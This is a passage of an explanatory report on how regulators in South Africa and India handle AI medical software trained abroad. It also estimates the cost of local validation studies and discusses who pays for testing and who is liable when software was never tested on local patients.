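- In an abridged review, SAHPRA examines only part of the file, such as matters specific to South Africa.
- In recognition, it accepts another body's decision.
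- In work sharing, several regulators divide an assessment between them.
- In verification, it confirms that the product is the same one the other authority assessed.

SAHPRA issued the final guideline, SAHPRA's *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* (2026), in February 2026.

Verification works well for a product such as a syringe, which behaves in much the same way in Boston and Durban. A buyer of AI software also needs to know how it performs in the population where it will be used. Version 7 of CAD4TB is the same program everywhere, but it needed a far lower threshold in South Africa's national survey than in an earlier evaluation. Even a perfect verification of the software would not show a regulator this difference.

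SAHPRA asks in *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) whether a device trained on foreign data performs equally well on local populations. Companies have to justify gaps in their data and reduce the resulting risk, for example through warnings on the label or duties after the sale. SAHPRA may demand more information to confirm that a product suits South Africa, even if regulators elsewhere have approved it.

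However, when SAHPRA published those requirements in September 2025, it had not begun registering individual medical devices, so it had no registration process in which to judge answers to the question about local patients. It licensed the companies that made or imported devices, and each company listed its products. Spotlight's *Medical devices aren’t regulated in SA, but that is set to change* (2025) dates the regulator's legal mandate to an amendment that came into force in 2017.

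The requirements can also favour foreign evidence over local evidence. Software that directly influences important clinical decisions will probably fall into one of the two highest risk classes. For those classes, SAHPRA asks for earlier approval in Australia, Brazil, Canada, the EU, Japan or the United States, or prequalification by WHO. The American company would already have this, but a South African developer that had tested its model thoroughly in Durban and never sold it abroad would not. Under the draft reliance guideline, a device with no recognised foreign approval can still be approved after a full evaluation, but this takes longer.

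### India's "shall" and "may"

India asks for more explanation of foreign evidence, but developers may be able to avoid a local test. The Central Drugs Standard Control Organization (CDSCO), which regulates devices, says its current guidance describes existing practice under rules from 2017. BioSpectrum India's *CDSCO releases guidance document on medical device software* (2026) reported the guidance's release in July.

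According to CDSCO's *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026), a company whose software has no approved equivalent in India needs permission for a clinical investigation. CDSCO can waive the investigation if it is satisfied with the existing safety and performance data, and if there is no evidence or "theoretical possibility" that the software will perform differently in the Indian population. Read literally, the second condition is very strict, since the chest X-ray model that worked in Delhi failed in neighbouring Sonipat, but in practice it depends on how officials interpret it.

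If India has already approved a similar product, the company compares its software with that product. The comparison covers intended use, type of algorithm, input data, training methods and, "if available", sensitivity and specificity.

The guidance requires disclosure but only recommends new tests. Companies "shall" justify the use of models trained or validated outside India, describe where their data came from, and provide evidence on bias and on performance in groups relevant to India. They "should" show that they have evaluated the software in representative populations and settings, and they "may" supplement foreign evidence with Indian validation. A company could reasonably conclude that a good written justification might be enough without new tests.

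After the sale, CDSCO expects licence holders to collect evidence from Indian health services and to monitor the software for falling performance and, in generative models, invented facts. The first measurements on Indian patients may therefore come from people whose care already depends on the software. Licence holders also need approval for any new version that affects safety or effectiveness.

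The company has now reached three foreign markets with evidence from three American hospitals. It has broken no rule, and each authority has asked a sensible question. Only the Norwegian guidance clearly calls for testing the software on the patients of the hospital that bought it.

### What one local study costs

A hospital needs 139 people with the disease to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points. The table shows the estimated cost of finding and testing them in a lower-income country. Only the price of a sputum test and the pace of 10 tests a day, 20 days a month, come from WHO's tuberculosis toolkit. Items marked "assumed" are round figures that readers should replace with local prices.

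| Item | Tuberculosis, 10% prevalence | Tuberculosis, 2% prevalence | Diabetic eye disease, 10% prevalence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,390 | 6,950 | 1,390 | 139 divided by prevalence |
| Months of recruitment | 7 | 35 | 7 | WHO's pace; assumed to hold for eyes |
| Sputum tests | $18,100 | $90,400 | none | WHO's $13 each |
| Expert grading | none | none | $10,400 | Assumed: three graders, five minutes each per patient, $30 an hour |
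| Data officer | $13,500 | $55,500 | $13,500 | Assumed: $1,500 a month, for recruitment plus two months |
| Nurse to enrol patients | $7,000 | $35,000 | $7,000 | Assumed: $1,000 a month |
| Statistician | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | Assumed: 20 days at $200 |
| Ethics approval and data permissions | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Assumed |
| Total | $43,600 | $185,900 | $35,900 | |

The totals leave out X-ray machines, cameras, the software licence and treatment for people found to be ill. They are also based on the assumption that everyone approached agrees to take part.

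Staff pay makes up more than half of the first total. Doubling it would bring the cost of the study to about $68,000, and halving it would bring the cost to about $31,000. A clinic that already gives every patient a sputum test would avoid the largest single expense. A case-control study on stored X-rays would cost even less, but would be less reliable for screening.

Prevalence affects the study's cost more than any of these prices do. At a prevalence of 2%, the study costs over four times as much and takes nearly three years, and the supplier will probably update the software in that time.

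Later tests can cost less than the first study. If the hospital keeps its images and test results, it can test a new version of the model on them for perhaps $2,500, assuming one month of the data officer's time and five days of the statistician's. A new study every three years, with a rerun in each of the two years between, would cost $48,600 over the three years, or about $16,200 a year. The language-model clinic in the previous section would spend about $950 on the 32 hours of doctors' reading after an update, at the same assumed rate.

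These sums are small for a large American health system but large for a clinic. AI Consult costs four cents a patient, so $43,600 would pay for about 1.1 million consultations, which is roughly how many Penda handles in three years.

### One study per hospital, per country or per product

The total cost depends mostly on the number of studies. Suppose ten countries each have 50 hospitals that want tuberculosis software, and three products are on sale. Assume prevalence is 10% everywhere, each extra site adds $5,000 to the cost of a study, and running another product on the same images adds $2,500.

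| Who runs a study | Studies | Total cost | Cost per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hospital, on the product it buys | 500 | $21.8 million | $43,600 |
| Every country, on all three products, at five hospitals | 10 | $686,000 | $1,370 |
| Every developer, on its own product, once | 3 | $131,000 | $260 |

The cheapest arrangement leaves at least seven of the ten countries without any test on their own patients. The national studies cover every country and let buyers compare products, but each study produces only an average across the participating hospitals. With about 28 cases from each of those hospitals, a country could measure a product's sensitivity at each one only to within about 11 percentage points, and it would have no results from the other 45 hospitals.

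After the national study, each hospital could run a short local check, using two weeks of a data officer's time and $650 of sputum tests for the first 50 people flagged. The 500 checks would cost $700,000, bringing the total, including the national study, to about $1.4 million, a sixteenth of the cost of full studies everywhere. The checks would show whether each hospital could handle the referrals and roughly how many were correct, but not how many cases the software missed.

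Only the hospital studies in the first row could measure that at every site, and many hospitals see too few cases to complete one.

### Making the developer pay

A buyer can put the cost of testing into the contract. It could hold back part of the price until the software passes a local test. It could also require the developer to announce updates, keep the old version available and let the hospital publish the results. This is attractive because the developer profits from the sale and can fix any problems the test finds.

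A developer that pays for a test wants to pass it, so it may choose the best-equipped hospital as the site or keep a bad result private. The first certified American testing laboratory would have allowed developers to withhold bad results. A contract can deal with both problems by letting the buyer choose the site and requiring publication whatever the result.

The cost of a study is harder to recover in a small market. If a country had ten hospitals that would each pay $2,000 a year for the software, the company would earn $20,000 a year there. A $43,600 study would cost more than two years' revenue, before any other costs. The company might decide not to sell there, and patients would go without software that could have worked well. In a country with 500 such hospitals, the same study would cost about 4% of the first year's revenue.

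Medical Brief reports that some device companies left South Africa voluntarily as regulatory requirements increased. It does not identify them as AI companies or blame the cost of validation, and some may have been selling poor products. Still, a regulator in a smaller country has reason to expect that companies would leave if it required more of them. Neighbouring countries could reduce that risk by accepting one joint study, and SAHPRA's draft guideline already provides for shared assessments across Africa. The study would need patients from each country, or some countries would still be using a model that had not been tested on their own patients.

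### Ministries, donors and insurers

A health ministry that buys for many hospitals has more bargaining power than any of them alone. It could require every bidder to take part in a national study, which costs $68,600 in the example above, and then choose between their products using the same evidence.

Ministries have their own reasons to avoid a test, though. A minister who has announced a national AI programme may not welcome a result that delays it by a year. Purchasing rules that favour the lowest bid also penalise a company that includes the cost of validation in its price, unless the tender requires every bidder to include it. And a government may test tools it depends on. India's National Health Authority, for example, will operate the BODH testing platform and also runs the public insurance scheme, where officials hope to automate claims.

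Donors already pay for some of the best evidence from poorer countries. The Gates Foundation helped fund the Penda trial and the Kano study, and Médecins Sans Frontières ran the tuberculosis project in Manila. These grants and projects were for particular tools in particular places, so a hospital elsewhere cannot apply to them for money to do its own validation.

Grants also suit an initial study better than yearly retesting. A donor can pay $43,600 once and publish a paper, but retesting costs $16,200 a year for as long as the hospital uses the software. A foundation that promotes AI in health may hope for good results, too. The Penda trial's main result was inconclusive, which suggests that this hope need not distort the findings, at least when the funder does not own the product.

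Insurers would gain from testing because they pay for needless referrals and for the late treatment of missed disease. But if one insurer funds a study, its competitors can use the results for free. Patients may also change insurer before a missed case becomes expensive. An insurer might prefer a threshold that saves it money but serves its members less well. In the South African cost estimates, the threshold with the lowest cost per case also found the fewest cases. A public insurer that covers everyone for life has less reason to choose such a threshold, because it will eventually pay for the missed cases.

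Companies that insure hospitals against negligence claims could charge less if a hospital has tested its software. They would first need evidence that testing reduces claims, which is hard to get while so few patients know that software read their X-ray.

### Who is liable when nobody tested

Suppose the X-ray software misses a woman's tuberculosis, the hospital sends her home, and she becomes seriously ill. The company never tested the software in her country, the regulator relied on a foreign approval, and the hospital used the recommended threshold.

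She could sue the company over a defective product. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. South Africa's Consumer Protection Act of 2008 also makes producers, importers, distributors and retailers liable for harm from unsafe goods without proof of negligence, and its definition of goods includes software.

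American law can give the company more protection. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law. This protection is much weaker for devices cleared because they resemble an earlier product, which is how most AI devices reach the market.

The company's best defence would be its instructions. If it had told buyers to use the software only in populations like those in its tests, or to validate it locally, it could argue that the hospital had misused the product. If it had recommended a single threshold for all adults, that argument would be weak.

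She could also sue the hospital for negligence, for which she would generally have to show that it fell below the standard of a reasonable hospital. Official guidance makes this easier to show. A Norwegian hospital that skipped validation would have to explain why it ignored Helsedirektoratet, as would a tuberculosis programme that ignored WHO by copying a threshold. Where there is no guidance and no other hospital tests its software, a court might find that skipping the test was normal practice.

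An injured patient is less likely to get compensation from the regulator. SAHPRA's draft makes a relying authority accountable for its decision, but this is an administrative principle and does not give the patient a right to payment.

Whoever she sues, she has to show that the failure to test caused her harm. She could use her software score to show this. In the South African survey, CAD4TB missed 36 of every 100 cases at a threshold of 50 and about 10 at a threshold of 3. A patient who scored 20 would be among the 26 caught only at the lower threshold. But she could prove this only if the hospital had kept her score and someone had done a local study to find the right threshold. Without that study, the hospital's failure to test would also leave her without the evidence she needs.

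The contract can improve or worsen a hospital's legal position. A large buyer might persuade the company to cover claims that arise from untested use. A small hospital may have to accept the company's standard terms, which could make it responsible for local validation even if it can't afford a study.
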